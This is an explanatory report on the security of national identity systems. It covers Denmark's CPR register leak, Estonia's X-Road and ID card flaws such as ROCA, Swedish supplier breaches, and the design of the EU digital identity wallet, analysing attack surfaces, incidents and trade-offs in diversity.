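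After the November incident, Egelund announced that the whole CPR system would be modernised, with tighter security and stricter access requirements. She also defended the system's openness, saying that society benefits greatly from being able to exchange some data fairly easily. Frølich (2026), in *Bekræfter nyt CPR-læk*, quotes her as adding that people must get used to the CPR number not being private.

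If the government halved the number of companies with access by tightening its requirements, it would remove about half of the accounts that an intruder could hijack. But any remaining account without an effective limit on lookups could still expose most of the register.

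## Separate registers joined by an exchange layer: Estonia's X-Road

In Denmark, an attacker used one hijacked account to reach most of a national register. Estonia spreads its data over many registers joined by an exchange layer, X-Road, which limits the requests each outside organisation can make to each register. The Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions (NIIS) maintains the software, which Finland also uses, and Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) runs the Estonian installation.

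### One query from start to finish

Suppose an official at a benefits agency needs a child's registered address, which the population register holds. The official logs in to the agency's own software, which has to check who they are and whether they are entitled to the address. X-Road authenticates organisations and leaves each one to check its own users, according to the specification *X-Road Security Architecture* (X-Road, 2019). The agency can include the official's identity in its request to the register.

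The agency's software passes the request to the agency's security server, a computer between its internal network and the internet. This server signs the request with the agency's key and looks up its destination in the global configuration, a signed set of files that lists X-Road's members, their security servers, and the certificate and time-stamping authorities that all members trust. Every security server downloads the configuration from a central server.

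The agency's server then connects directly to the population register's server over an encrypted line. Each server checks that the other's certificate comes from an approved authority, matches the one in the global configuration and is still valid. If any check fails, the exchange stops.

Next, the register's server checks whether the agency may use this service. According to X-Road's description of the security server, the owner of each register grants access service by service, and only to organisations that have signed an agreement with it. Joining X-Road does not by itself give a member access to anyone's data. If the agency has permission, the register looks up the address, and its server signs the answer and sends it directly to the agency, so neither the question nor the answer passes through the central server.

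Both security servers log the exchange. They periodically obtain a time stamp from an outside authority for a batch of logged messages, which proves that the messages existed by then. Batching makes the authority's workload depend on the number of servers rather than the number of messages. The signatures and time stamp prevent the agency from later denying its request and the register from denying its answer. This provides good evidence after a misuse, but only if someone notices the misuse.

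### What an intruder would gain from each part

The design makes it possible to work out roughly what a compromise of each part would expose.

| Compromised part | Personal data exposed | What else the intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| One agency's security server | Whatever other registers let that agency look up, and any answers in its log | Send queries in the agency's name |
| One register | Everything it holds on everyone it covers | Send false answers with a genuine signature |
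| The central server | None directly | Change who counts as a member, then pose as a real one |
| A certificate authority | None directly | Forge certificates, or declare genuine ones invalid and cut members off |
| A time-stamping authority | None | Cast doubt on when messages existed |

The last three rows involve no store of personal data, but the central server is much more dangerous than the other two if compromised. A forged server certificate isn't enough by itself because it must also match the one in the global configuration, but someone who controls the configuration can change the certificate listed there.

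X-Road's operator can block a compromised server by revoking its certificate or removing it from the configuration, and the other members continue as before. If the central server fails, the security servers keep working for a limited time. NIIS's *Resisting Failure* still describes the central server as one of the system's critical components.

The specification limits which services a member may use but describes no limit on how many people they may look up. At the Danish intruder's speed of about ten new people a second, a hijacked account with access to Estonia's population register could look up all of the country's roughly 1.4 million residents in under two days. X-Road records who used which service, when, and how large each message was, and a register's owner could build an alarm from those records.

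### Flaws disclosed in 2026

Two X-Road installations, such as those of two countries, can link up so that members of one can use services in the other. On 24 June 2026 the security company OffSeq reported a flaw in this arrangement to NIIS. According to OffSeq's *Cross-instance configuration poisoning in X-Road*, an attacker who controlled one installation could have overwritten its partner's global configuration and then impersonated any of the partner's members. The false configuration would have survived routine updates until someone removed it by hand.

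NIIS rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10 for severity, and not higher because an attacker needed an existing link between the two installations and a privileged position in one of them. NIIS released a fix on 3 July, nine days after the report, and OffSeq describes no attack that used the flaw. For a time, though, the security of one country's registers could depend on how well another country protected its installation.

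OffSeq reported a second flaw the same day. Its *Pre-authentication denial of service in X-Road signature verification* explains that any registered member could have overloaded another member's security server and interrupted its exchanges. The flaw could only disrupt service and exposed no data.

NIIS's *X-Road v7.8 Release Notes* (2026) link 14 further repairs in the July and September updates to published security advisories, and at least six of these concern the global configuration. The list may be long only because more people were looking for flaws. But every member runs the same security server software, so any flaw in it is present in many organisations at once.

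Each member also has to install the repairs itself, which takes longer than the nine days NIIS needed to write the first one. X-Road lets a register refuse queries from members whose software is older than a version it chooses, and a ministry that loses access to the population register this way has a strong reason to update.

### The 286,438 document photos

In 2021, a Tallinn hacker downloaded other people's passport and identity card photos, one query at a time, through a service that let people download their own. The hacker never entered the identity documents database. RIA's *The Police and Border Guard Board and the Information System Authority stopped* (2021) puts the number of photos at 286,438, equal to about a fifth of Estonia's population.

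RIA ran the service and apologised for the flaw. Requests had to pass checks involving five subsystems, but one RIA application did not test thoroughly enough whether they were genuine, and it accepted forged certificates. The flaw had existed for several years. The hacker needed each person's name and personal code in advance, and both are available from public sources such as the land register. The break-in therefore revealed only the photo, out of the three fields police found on the suspect's computer.

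On 16 July SK ID Solutions, the company that issued the certificates on identity cards, told RIA about an unusual number of queries. RIA found the mass download on 21 July and closed the service, and police arrested a suspect two days later. If the whole theft took place in those five days, the thief downloaded about 57,000 photos a day, and closing the service on 16 July would have prevented most of it. RIA has not published the start date, so closing it then might have prevented less.

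Estonia's policy of keeping data in separate databases only partly explains why the loss was limited to photos, though RIA credits the policy for it. Separation explains why the hacker got no tax or health records. But RIA says the hacker also got no other document data, which is in the same database as the photos. That data stayed safe because the service returned only a photo. A country with one central database and an equally narrow service would also have lost only the photos.

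X-Road did not prevent the theft, and RIA does not blame it. The check that failed was an identity check, which X-Road leaves to the organisations that use it. A security server would have had no basis for blocking a query that the state's own application had approved.

RIA had made a different mistake shortly before. An access-rights system in the state portal, eesti.ee, showed its users the names, personal codes, employers and positions of other authorised people. RIA's *Trends and challenges in Cyber Security 3rd Quarter 2021* (2022) explains that the system dated from years earlier, when the approach to privacy was much less strict. RIA's *Data on more than 300,000 people were available on the state portal* adds that people used the system only about 120 times a month in the first half of 2021. Far fewer than 300,000 people therefore probably had their details viewed.

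### The pharmacy loyalty cards

One of Estonia's largest thefts of personal data took place outside the state's systems. In early 2024 intruders copied a backup of customer data from Allium UPI, which runs the loyalty programme of the Apotheka pharmacy chain. RIA's *Lessons from a massive data leak* reports that the backup, which covered 2014 to 2020, held nearly 700,000 personal codes, more than 400,000 email addresses, about 60,000 home addresses and about 30,000 phone numbers. For some customers, the data also showed which over-the-counter medicines they had bought.

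ERR News' *Company fined €3 million over Apotheka loyalty program data breach* reports that the Data Protection Inspectorate put the number of people affected at more than 750,000, including children. Either figure is about half of Estonia's population, though some customers from those years will have died or moved abroad.

The Inspectorate found that the company lacked basic security measures and that intruders had got in repeatedly. The Record reports that police suspect a 25-year-old man of logging in with an administrator's details but have not established how he got the password. By June 2026 they were seeking a second suspect internationally, according to the Russian-language Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости (*Полиция установила второго подозреваемого по делу об одной из крупнейших краж*, 2026). In September a county court upheld the Inspectorate's €3 million fine, and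 Allium UPI said it would appeal (Деловые ведомости, *Суд оставил в силе штраф в 3 млн евро за утечку данных*, 2026).

The data came from a private company's server, and X-Road was not involved. The separation of registers kept the intruders from reaching prescription data. But Estonia's use of one code everywhere made the theft worse. A shop's customer list carries the same code as a person's tax and population records, and a thief can match it exactly with any other stolen list that includes the code.

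In 2020 three pharmacy chains let customers of their online shops see another person's valid prescriptions by entering that person's code. The Inspectorate gave them one day to stop or face a €100,000 penalty, according to EDPB's *The Estonian Data Protection Inspectorate obliged e-pharmacies to immediately terminate access* (2020). Had the practice continued, each of those 700,000 codes could have given access to somebody's prescriptions. Pharmacies have good reasons to look up prescriptions, so checking only which organisation made a request would not have caught this.

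### Ways around the exchange layer

RIA's *Cyber Security in Estonia* (2026) reports a record 10,185 incidents in 2025. Most were fraud, phishing and malicious redirects, in which criminals deceive people directly. The total covers the whole country, so it does not measure how safe the state's registers are.

In one of these frauds, the fraudsters did gain access to state data, by persuading about 1,500 people to enter the PIN that opened their eesti.ee accounts. RIA's *Situation in cyberspace* stresses that this was neither a data leak nor a security flaw, which is fair as a description of the software. But the portal brings together information about a person that the registers keep apart. Each victim therefore had many kinds of data exposed, whereas the photo theft exposed only one kind for each of its many victims.

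Attackers also got into remote-access equipment at two state authorities, probably before the manufacturer had released a patch (RIA's *2025 brought another record number of vulnerabilities*). Such equipment lets staff connect to an agency's internal network from outside. An intruder who gets in this way is already behind the security server and may reach the agency's own data without sending a query through X-Road.

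In the most recent case, which is still open, police detained a man on 3 September 2026 on suspicion of illegally downloading patient data. *Полиция расследует крупную утечку данных пациентов* (Деловые ведомости, 2026) describes the leak as major. The arrest does not establish how the data was obtained, so the case is not yet evidence for or against X-Road.

### The "once only" rule and its copies

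Under Estonia's "once only" rule, the state should ask people for a fact once and then reuse it, so the benefits agency in the example fetches the child's address instead of asking the parent and keeping its own list. This can prevent a disclosure outright, because the agency has no list of addresses to steal.

However, agencies that keep no copies need accounts to query the original. Suppose 20 agencies each keep a copy of everyone's address, and each copy has a 2% chance of leaking in a year. The chance that at least one leaks is 33%. If the agencies delete their copies and query the population register instead, that risk disappears. But if an intruder has a 2% chance of taking over each agency's account in a year, and lookups are unlimited, the chance that an intruder can collect everyone's address is again 33%. The rule therefore protects people much better when accounts have lookup limits.

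X-Road can also create copies of its own. By default, a security server logs the full content of every message unencrypted and keeps it in its database for 30 days before deleting it. Administrators are supposed to move archived logs to long-term storage. The population register answers about 1.3 million requests a day, so with these settings its log would hold some 39 million exchanges at any time. An agency that deletes its address list but logs every answer this way still holds copies of addresses it has requested. Members can encrypt the log or leave out message content, and time-stamping still works without the content.

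The rule also applies only to the state. Allium UPI collected names, codes and addresses directly from its customers, and it still had a backup of data up to ten years old when intruders broke in.

### What the data tracker reveals

The state portal has a data tracker that shows residents who has requested their data from various databases. The tracker cannot stop a lookup, but it may deter officials who know that the person they look up can see it, and it lets victims discover misuse that would trigger no alarm. A similar tracker might have exposed the employee in Copenhagen's marriage office, because people with no wedding planned might have questioned why the office had requested their data.

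How often this works depends on how many people check the tracker. If each victim has a 1% chance of checking it in a given month and recognising a suspicious entry, a snoop who looks up one person has a 99% chance of going unnoticed that month. With 70 victims, as in Copenhagen, the chance that at least one notices is about half. With 286,438 victims it is practically certain, but by then the data has been taken, and an automatic alarm would have been faster.

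The tracker is weakest against impersonation. In the photo theft, RIA's system treated each request as coming from the person in the picture, so a log of those requests would presumably have shown people looking at their own photos. The same applies to the 1,500 hijacked portal accounts. The tracker also cannot show the theft of a backup, because copying a file sends no query to the register.

### Willemson's argument

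In slides for a 2022 event of the EU's data protection supervisor, the Estonian cryptographer Jan Willemson argues that worries about a central identity miss the main problem (EDPS, *Digital identity*, 2022). In the Estonian approach, an organisation asks questions about one identifier, such as whether its holder may drive or claim child support. The alternative treats identity as a bundle of separate certificates, such as one for driving and another for buying alcohol. Supporters of this alternative fear that a central identity makes privacy violations easier.

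Willemson replies that authorities issue the separate certificates too, and still keep the databases behind them. Anyone who obtains the attributes in those databases can easily work out whom they describe, so removing the common number achieves little. The right remedy, Willemson argues, is to secure the datasets better, which Estonia has tried to do with a national security standard for registers and with X-Road. Willemson thinks wallets solve a similar problem but add unnecessary complexity.

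The slides contain no evidence that re-identification is easy, and experiments by Lermen and colleagues suggest that its difficulty depends heavily on the data. A common code removes that uncertainty, so it still helps a thief, though less than critics sometimes suppose.

Re-identification also works only on data that the thief already has. Putting a name to a stolen tax record reveals what that person earned, but not their medical history, which is in a register that nobody has broken into. The argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on missing names or numbers for protection, but it does not justify merging registers. Willemson does not propose merging them, and X-Road, which the slides recommend, exists because they are separate.

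Willemson concludes that central identity poses no major risk in itself if the registers have adequate security. That condition is difficult to meet in Estonia because it must hold for every list that carries the personal code, including a pharmacy's old backup, which a standard for state registers does not cover. If 100 such lists each have a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one leaks is 63%. Halving the risk for each list lowers that to 39%. Some leaks will still happen even with better security, and keeping the registers separate limits how much each one reveals.

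Keeping registers separate does little for people whose data is in the one that leaks. In 2026, attackers took data on 1.2 million people, roughly two-thirds of the population, from Latvia's Road Traffic Safety Directorate, which deals only with road traffic. Ineta Ziemele, a judge at the EU's Court of Justice, said that the directorate could have avoided the incident and that all 1.2 million had a right to compensation, according to Daily Baltic's *EU judge says CSDD data breach victims deserve compensation* (2026).

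## Shared chips, software and suppliers

Separate registers limit the damage from a break-in only if they fail independently. A shared failure happens when one flaw breaks many systems at once because they use the same component, such as a chip, a program or a supplier's servers. Having different owners, staff and passwords doesn't protect the systems if the flaw is in something they all bought. In the example of ten registers, a shared flaw with a small annual probability accounted for nearly all the risk of losing all ten.

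Governments share many components because few companies make secure chips or run public IT systems. The best-documented flaw in a shared component is the one researchers found in 2017 in the chips on Estonian identity cards.

### Predictable keys on identity cards

An Estonian identity card holds two secret keys, one for logging in and one for signing documents. In 2017 the cards used RSA, a method in which the secret key consists of two very large prime numbers and the public key contains their product. If a chip picks the primes at random, working them out from the product takes far too long to be practical.

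Cards issued from October 2014 had a chip from the German company Infineon. The chip's software built each prime used in a key from a large, fixed number and two smaller secret ones, probably to save time. In 2017, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, showed that this pattern made it possible to compute a card's private key from its public key. The flaw became known as ROCA, after the paper's title.

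Each prime in one of these keys has 1,024 binary digits. Figures in *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by Cybernetica, an Estonian company that worked on the repair, imply that only about 317 binary digits' worth of each prime was secret. Nobody could try that many possibilities one by one, but the pattern allowed a mathematical shortcut. The chip's random number generator worked properly, but the software used too little of its output.

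Nemec and colleagues estimated that computing one key on rented computers would cost at most $40,305, and on average half that. An attacker who already had enough hardware would pay at most $944 per key for electricity. A mass attack would have been harder than the electricity cost implies, because at the speed the researchers measured, a million processor cores would have needed about 53 years to compute one key for each of 750,000 cards. The same cores could have computed one key for each of 1,000 chosen officials in under four weeks.

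An attacker therefore had to pay again for each victim, whereas the intruder in Denmark could look up another person at almost no cost. At $20,000 a key, robbing an ordinary cardholder made little sense, but a spy agency might have been willing to pay that much to sign documents as a particular minister.

The same flaw in an issuer's signing key would have been much worse, because an attacker who spent $20,000 once could have forged credentials for a whole country. Nemec and colleagues checked thousands of certificates that states use to sign passport data, and the authorities that web browsers trust, and found no flawed keys.

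### How far the flaw had spread

Nemec and colleagues estimated that tens of millions of devices or more had the flaw. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), the state's official review of the case, gives a figure of at least a billion chips. It lists ten other places that used such chips in identity documents, including Slovakia, Spain, Taiwan and Brazil. The flaw came from the manufacturer, so national borders and separate databases did not limit its reach.

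The flaw also affected the security chips that protect encrypted disks in many computers. Ten of the 41 laptop models that Nemec and colleagues examined had flawed chips. An official could have had both a flawed card and a flawed laptop, so two apparently separate protections could have failed for the same reason.

Infineon's software had passed demanding security certifications and had been in use since at least 2012. The researchers found the pattern without seeing the code, by studying large numbers of keys that the chips had produced. Estonia was the only country where they could measure the problem on a large scale, because it had a public directory of citizens' public keys. Of 130,152 randomly selected citizens, about 55% had flawed keys. An attacker could also have used the directory to get the public keys needed to compute private ones.

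### From warning to renewal

The dates below come from RIA's announcements, except the paper's publication date, which comes from *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020), a thesis based on interviews with 41 experts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 August 2017 | The researchers warn RIA |
| 5 September 2017 | RIA announces the flaw, having restricted access to the directory of public keys |
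| 25 October 2017 | RIA releases an update for the cards |
| 30 October 2017 | The researchers publish the full paper |
| 31 October 2017 | Mass renewal begins |
| 3 November 2017 | Police suspend the certificates of 760,000 cards |
| 31 March 2018 | Renewal ends, with 494,000 cards renewed |
| 1 April 2018 | The state permanently revokes the certificates of almost 300,000 cards |

An organisation can use a warning about a component only if it knows it has that component. Estonia could have known about the flaw in its cards earlier. Postimees' *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet* reports that Austria cancelled a provider's certificates issued before 9 June 2017 and sent out a notice. RIA read the notice and decided that it did not concern Estonian cards, although the cause was the same flaw. A representative of Gemalto, which made the cards, said he had told Estonia about the problem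 in June, but Estonian agencies replied that the information had been very vague.

RIA first counted almost 750,000 flawed cards (*Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip*, 2017) and later about 800,000 (*Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis*, 2017). The renewed and revoked cards add up to the higher number. The first count was probably lower because Estonia kept issuing flawed cards for eight weeks after the warning, until the update was ready. Police suspended only 760,000 cards, probably because some holders had already renewed theirs.

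Police saw no reason to suspend anything when a summary of the research came out, according to RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*. They reversed that decision four days after the full paper appeared. The delay left people at some risk, but a suspension before 25 October would have locked out hundreds of thousands of people with no way to renew.

### No known leak or misuse

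The danger from ROCA was impersonation. Someone who computed a person's key could have logged in as that person and read whatever the state's services show them, or signed a contract in their name. No register leaked, although some accounts treat ROCA as a leak of 750,000 people's records.

When the state revoked the last flawed certificates, RIA knew of no misuse, according to its *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). Misuse could have gone undetected, because a login with a computed key looks the same as a login by the cardholder. The cost of computing each key is a better reason to think that any misuse was rare.

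Documents signed before the crisis kept their legal force because, as Cybernetica explains, their time stamps can prove they were signed before the flaw became public. However, an attacker could have found the flaw earlier and kept it secret.

### Why the repair worked

Estonia could repair most cards without replacing them, largely because it already had a system for updating them over the internet. It had previously used this system to replace certificates that contained coding errors. Cardholders needed only a computer and a card reader. Cybernetica estimated that designing, certifying and handing out new cards would have taken at least a year.

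The update also needed a safe method to switch to. The chip supported elliptic curves, a different kind of mathematics that the flaw did not affect. Longer RSA keys would not have worked because the chip could not generate keys of a suitable length. Much of the other software was ready for elliptic curves because Mobile-ID, which keeps a person's keys on a special SIM card, had switched to them some years before. RIA's review concludes that the damage would have been much more severe if the card had contained only one cryptographic library.

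The system could not cope at first with so many people renewing at once, and police opened temporary service points in shopping centres at weekends. By the deadline, people had renewed 95% of the cards used electronically in the previous year. Most of the unrenewed cards had not been used electronically at all. Because police had suspended the certificates before revoking them, holders could still renew from home during those five months.

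Mobile-ID also gave some people another way to log in, but it had only 160,000 users even after the crisis brought in 26,000 more, while about 520,000 people used cards electronically. Some services accepted only the card. A backup helps only people who already have it or can get it quickly, and only with services that accept it.

Estonia had one supplier making its cards at a time. ERR News' *Supreme Court rejects appeal of ID-card producer regarding public tender* reports that Gemalto (formerly Trüb) produced the cards from 2001 until its contract expired at the end of 2018, when the French company Idemia replaced it. The cards still varied by age, and about 500,000 of the country's 1.3 million did not have the flaw, mostly because they were older and had a different chip.

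### Keys made outside the chip

Before the ROCA warning, Arnis Parsovs of the University of Tartu had found a different problem by studying certificates from the same public directory. *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* (Parsovs, 2020) reports that the manufacturer had generated some private keys outside the chip, contrary to the security requirements. In several cases it had put the same private key on different people's cards, so they could have impersonated each other. A separate manufacturing fault corrupted some public keys, and in one case this made it possible to recover the full private key.

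Parsovs reported the problem to RIA in February 2017, but confirmation took more than a year, partly because of the ROCA vulnerability. Experts then counted 74,581 cards with keys generated outside the chip, according to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*. About 12,500 were still valid, and the police invalidated their certificates from 1 June 2018, according to ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*. All the affected cards had been renewed at police service points. Cards renewed at home did not have the problem.

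Arne Ansper of Cybernetica suggested that Gemalto might have wanted to save time, because a chip can take minutes to generate a key. Gemalto denied any violation. ERR News' *Gemalto* reports that the police later sued the company for €152 million, a sum it called disproportionate.

If anyone had kept copies of these keys, the damage could in practice have been more widespread than from ROCA. A thief with the copies could have impersonated tens of thousands of people without paying to compute any keys. There is no evidence that anyone did keep copies, and Ansper doubted that an investigation could ever settle the question.

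Security auditors missed the practice for five years. Harrik reports on the Estonian science news site Novaator that Parsovs considered the cards' certification "just a formality". RIA's deputy head, Margus Arm, replied that an audit checks whether an organisation follows its rules and cannot find a fault in the rules themselves. His reply does not explain this case well, because the rules already required the chip to generate the keys.

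Parsovs would prefer a design that stays secure even if the manufacturer is dishonest. Each key could be split between several parties so that none of them can use it alone, but Parsovs says this still needs a lot of research. Parsovs also thinks the state needs to investigate incidents more openly. In 2012 officials found a flaw in every card issued in 2011 and kept the details secret. Arm said an attacker would have needed the physical card, which made that flaw less dangerous than ROCA.

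### Shared suppliers in Sweden

On 12 March 2026 the Swedish branch of the IT company CGI confirmed a security incident after a hacker published source code from a government platform. The code supports logins to the Swedish Tax Agency with BankID, the electronic identity that Swedish banks developed, according to BeyondMachines' *Sweden Investigates Source Code Leak of E-Government Platform Following CGI Sverige Breach*.

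CGI confirmed that intruders had reached a few internal test servers and taken an older version of the source code for a service that lets agencies accept BankID logins. CGI said they had not reached live systems or operational data, and the Tax Agency saw no effect on its own work. Biometric Update's headline, *Sweden's BankID breached by hacker group as gov't prepares e-ID launch*, goes further than the evidence, because nobody has confirmed that the intruders got into BankID itself.

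Other claims have not been settled. Journalists at the newspaper Dagens Nyheter reviewed some of the files and reported finding passwords and encryption keys. The hackers also offered databases of personal data and signed documents for sale, but an offer does not prove the data is genuine. Even a test password can be dangerous if someone has also used it on a live system. The published code may also help attackers, because they can now use AI to search it for flaws that remain in the current version.

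A different Swedish case did more harm. Biometric Update describes a ransomware attack on the IT supplier Miljödata that hit about 200 municipalities and regions, with data on 1.5 million people reportedly stolen. Each body was legally responsible for its own records, but sharing a supplier exposed them all to the same attack. If each body had run its own system, a thief would have needed roughly 200 break-ins to get the same data.

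MCF's *Policyer för ett starkare cybersäkerhetsarbete* (2026), a set of policies from Sweden's civil defence agency, describes the country's IT services as highly concentrated. It also discusses dependence on single suppliers and reused code, and software bills of materials, which list the components in a program. Such a list might have helped RIA recognise that the Austrian warning concerned Estonia.

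BankID is a large shared dependency that can fail without anyone breaking into it. A flood of traffic took it offline for hours in 2025, and its more than 8.6 million users could not log in to their banks. The Swedish government planned to launch its own alternative, Sverige-ID, on 1 December 2026.

### What diversity costs

A second login method protects against outages, but it gives impostors another method to attack. Suppose each method has a 2% annual chance of a flaw that lets impostors in and forces the state to switch it off. The risks of impostors getting in and of people being locked out depend on whether logging in requires one method or both.

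| Arrangement | Chance that impostors can get in | Chance that people cannot log in |
|---|---|---|
| One method | 2% | 2% |
| Two methods, either one is enough | 4% | 0.04% |
| Two methods, both required | 0.04% | 4% |

These figures assume that the methods fail independently. If both methods also rely on a chip with a 0.5% annual chance of a serious flaw, each 0.04% figure rises to about 0.54%. Most of the benefit remains, but the shared chip accounts for nearly all of the risk that is left.

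Estonia mostly uses the middle arrangement, in which a person can choose how to log in. Parsovs considers the card much safer in several respects than Mobile-ID or Smart-ID, the smartphone app. Fraudsters were stealing from dozens of Mobile-ID and Smart-ID users every month, while documented abuse of the card was rare. Banks and agencies could limit this risk by accepting the weaker methods for routine tasks and requiring the card, or two methods together, for large payments, but that would bring back some of the dependence on the card.

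Diversity also requires money and staff time. Idemia's five-year contract was worth about €40 million, and a second card maker would mean another chip to certify and support. During the ROCA repair, developers had to change card drivers, service providers' websites and file encryption for a single type of card. With two types, they would have to test every later change on both.

Sometimes a government cannot find a suitable second supplier. Estonia's tender for a new mobile identity service ended without a winner because the only final bid, from a Belgian company, did not meet expectations. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) then extended the existing Mobile-ID arrangement for five years.

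Products from two brands can also contain the same part. Infineon supplied its software to other companies that built products on its chips, so a government could have bought from two of them and found the flaw in both products. Diversity is therefore worth paying for mainly in the component most likely to fail for everyone, and only after checking what the products contain. For Estonia, a second algorithm on the same card was probably better value than a second card maker. It would not have helped with the keys Gemalto generated outside the chip, because a dishonest or careless manufacturer can mishandle keys for any algorithm.

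### Who finds a shared flaw first

A defender can spread the cost of reviewing a shared component over everyone the repair protects, just as an attacker can spread the cost of finding a flaw over many victims. If a million cards use the component, a $100,000 AI-assisted review costs ten cents a card. But each customer has an incentive to let another pay. RIA's review suggests that governments pool their influence when they buy and certify technology, which could include paying for component reviews together.

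Defenders benefit less from seeing the code first when chips are closed, like Infineon's, because only the maker can examine it. Secrecy also offers limited protection, since the researchers who found ROCA needed only keys and statistics, without the code. AI could make that kind of analysis easier for criminals too.

Researchers found both ROCA and the keys generated outside the chip, and reported them to the authorities. This record favours defenders, but it leaves out any flaws that attackers found and kept secret. Neither case involved AI review, so they are weak evidence of whether attackers or defenders would find flaws first if both could search faster.

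Finding a flaw first is also not enough if the repair takes too long. The researchers warned Estonia two months before full publication, and RIA needed 56 days to release an update. If AI lets other people find the same flaw within weeks, a private warning will leave less time for the repair. A state could shorten the repair by keeping a tested update to a second algorithm ready, with enough server capacity for everyone to renew at once. Cardholders would still have to install the update, and in Estonia fewer than half had done so a month after the suspension.

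## Credentials held by the citizen: the EU digital identity wallet

The EU digital identity wallet is a phone app meant to do the same job as an Estonian identity card and to carry other credentials, such as a driving licence or a degree. The holder can show only part of a credential. The registers behind these credentials stay where they were, so wallets change what banks, shops and hotels collect more than they change what the state holds.

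### What the regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) requires every member state to offer at least one wallet by 24 December 2026, 24 months after the first detailed rules took effect. Nobody has to use a wallet. According to RIA's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, the wallet will generally be free, and Estonians can keep using their identity cards and Mobile-ID.

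Public bodies that require electronic identification must accept wallets. Banks, telecoms companies and other firms that must use strong authentication for their customers have to accept them too, but they have another year to comply.

According to a European Parliament summary, people must be able to use the app to store and present data under their sole control, online and in some cases offline, and to generate pseudonyms. They must also be able to use selective disclosure, which means showing some attributes in a credential while withholding the rest.

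### Which countries have a working wallet

According to the tracker *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), last updated on 26 October, three member states (Denmark, France and Italy) have live apps that still await formal EU notification. Apparently none has a certified wallet. Denmark's AltID can confirm a person's age and identity but lacks some of the functions a full EU wallet needs. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) also put the number of countries with live apps at three in September and predicted that the other 24 would miss the deadline.

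Gatis Ozols, a senior official at Latvia's digital ministry, went further in December and said that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The two assessments differ mainly in whether they count an uncertified app. Ozols pointed out that the European Commission was still working on the certification requirements.

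Latvia now expects its wallet in the first half of 2027, and Germany plans to launch one called d-you on 2 January, nine days late. Sweden is putting a first version on a test platform this month. Romania's position is unclear. *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (Liang, 2026) reported the launch of an app called ROWallet in September, but the tracker lists only a closed pilot there.

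Security certification is further behind than the apps. A draft from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, said that no security standard for wallets was "available or foreseen to be available by the end of the year", according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*. Developers do have a shared set of functional tests, released with the latest technical blueprint in July. A wallet could pass them all and still be easy to break into, and Biometric Update's *Conformance framework for EU Digital Identity Wallets arrives with ARF v3.0* notes that cybersecurity needs separate certification.

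The full system isn't running anywhere, so it has no breach record to compare with Aadhaar's 16-year record. Anyone judging its safety has to rely mainly on the design.

### From the register to the phone

The *European Digital Identity Wallet Architecture and Reference Framework* (2025), now in version 3.0, sets out how wallets, issuers and relying parties should work together, but leaves each country to build its own wallet.

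Suppose Marta installs her country's wallet app. The app gets a pair of keys, one secret and one public, and the wallet provider assures the issuer that the app is genuine and the secret key is well protected. Marta then proves who she is, for example with the chip in her identity card. The issuer fetches her name, date of birth and other details from the national register, adds her wallet's public key and signs the result. This credential, called "person identification data", is the wallet's equivalent of an identity card. Universities, licensing offices and others can add their own credentials.

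When Marta presents a credential, the relying party sends her phone a fresh random number, and the phone signs it with the secret key. A thief who copies the credential without the key cannot produce that signature, so the copy is harder to misuse than a photocopy of an identity card.

The scheme works only if nobody can copy the key. *TechDispatch #3/2025*, from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes two kinds of protection on a phone. A secure element is a physically separate environment for keys, while a trusted execution environment isolates sensitive operations from the phone's other software.

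Not every phone has a chip certified to the level that national identity requires. Some wallet designs therefore keep users' keys in secure hardware on the provider's servers, which sign when the phone sends a request. The keys needed to use the credentials could then all be in one data centre, even though the credentials themselves may still be on the phones.

### Salted hashes and single-use copies

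Selective disclosure relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from data. The same data always gives the same hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The issuer signs a list of hashes of Marta's attributes rather than the attributes themselves. To prove that she is over 18, Marta's phone sends the signed list and only the over-18 attribute. The relying party computes that attribute's hash and checks that it is on the list.

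Plain hashes would be easy to defeat by guessing. Living people have only about 40,000 possible dates of birth, so a computer could hash them all in a moment and find the match. The issuer therefore mixes a long random number, called a salt, into each attribute before hashing it. Marta's phone reveals an attribute's salt only when it reveals the attribute.

This hides the other attributes, but the signature, the hashes and the wallet's public key are unique to that credential and would be the same every time it was used. Two shops that compared their records could see that the same person had visited both, even if neither knew her name.

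The remedy is to issue credentials in batches. Marta's phone receives many copies with different salts, keys and signatures, and uses each once. *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet* (Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026) calls this "rather costly". If 10 million people each used their wallets twice a day, issuers would need to sign 7.3 billion copies a year.

Issuers also need a way to cancel credentials, for example when Marta loses her phone. They can publish a list that marks each copy as valid or revoked. The relying party downloads the whole list, so the issuer doesn't learn whose credential is being checked. A month's supply for those 10 million people would be 600 million copies, or 75 megabytes at one bit each. Issuers can split that into shorter lists, but downloading a shorter list reveals more about who is being checked. They can also issue copies that expire within a day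 and never need revoking, but then phones must fetch new ones at least daily.

### Who may ask, and for what

Relying parties have to register before they can ask wallets for data. The EU's registration rules call for national registers that both people and software can read. The rules apply from 24 December 2026, according to Boldrin's slides for an event of the UN's telecommunications agency.

A relying party can receive two certificates when it registers. One proves its identity, and the other states which data it may request and for what purpose, according to AEPD's *Response to ARF Discussion topics*. Under the framework's *annex 2 high level requirements*, the wallet must show the user who is asking and for which attributes, and send nothing until the user agrees. In the German design described in BMI's *wallet relying party authentication*, the wallet also compares each request with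 the registration and warns the user if the relying party asks for more than it registered.

Unlike Denmark's register, a wallet can check a company's request against what that company is entitled to ask for. The customer also has to take part in every disclosure, so an intruder can't quietly query the whole population through one company's account.

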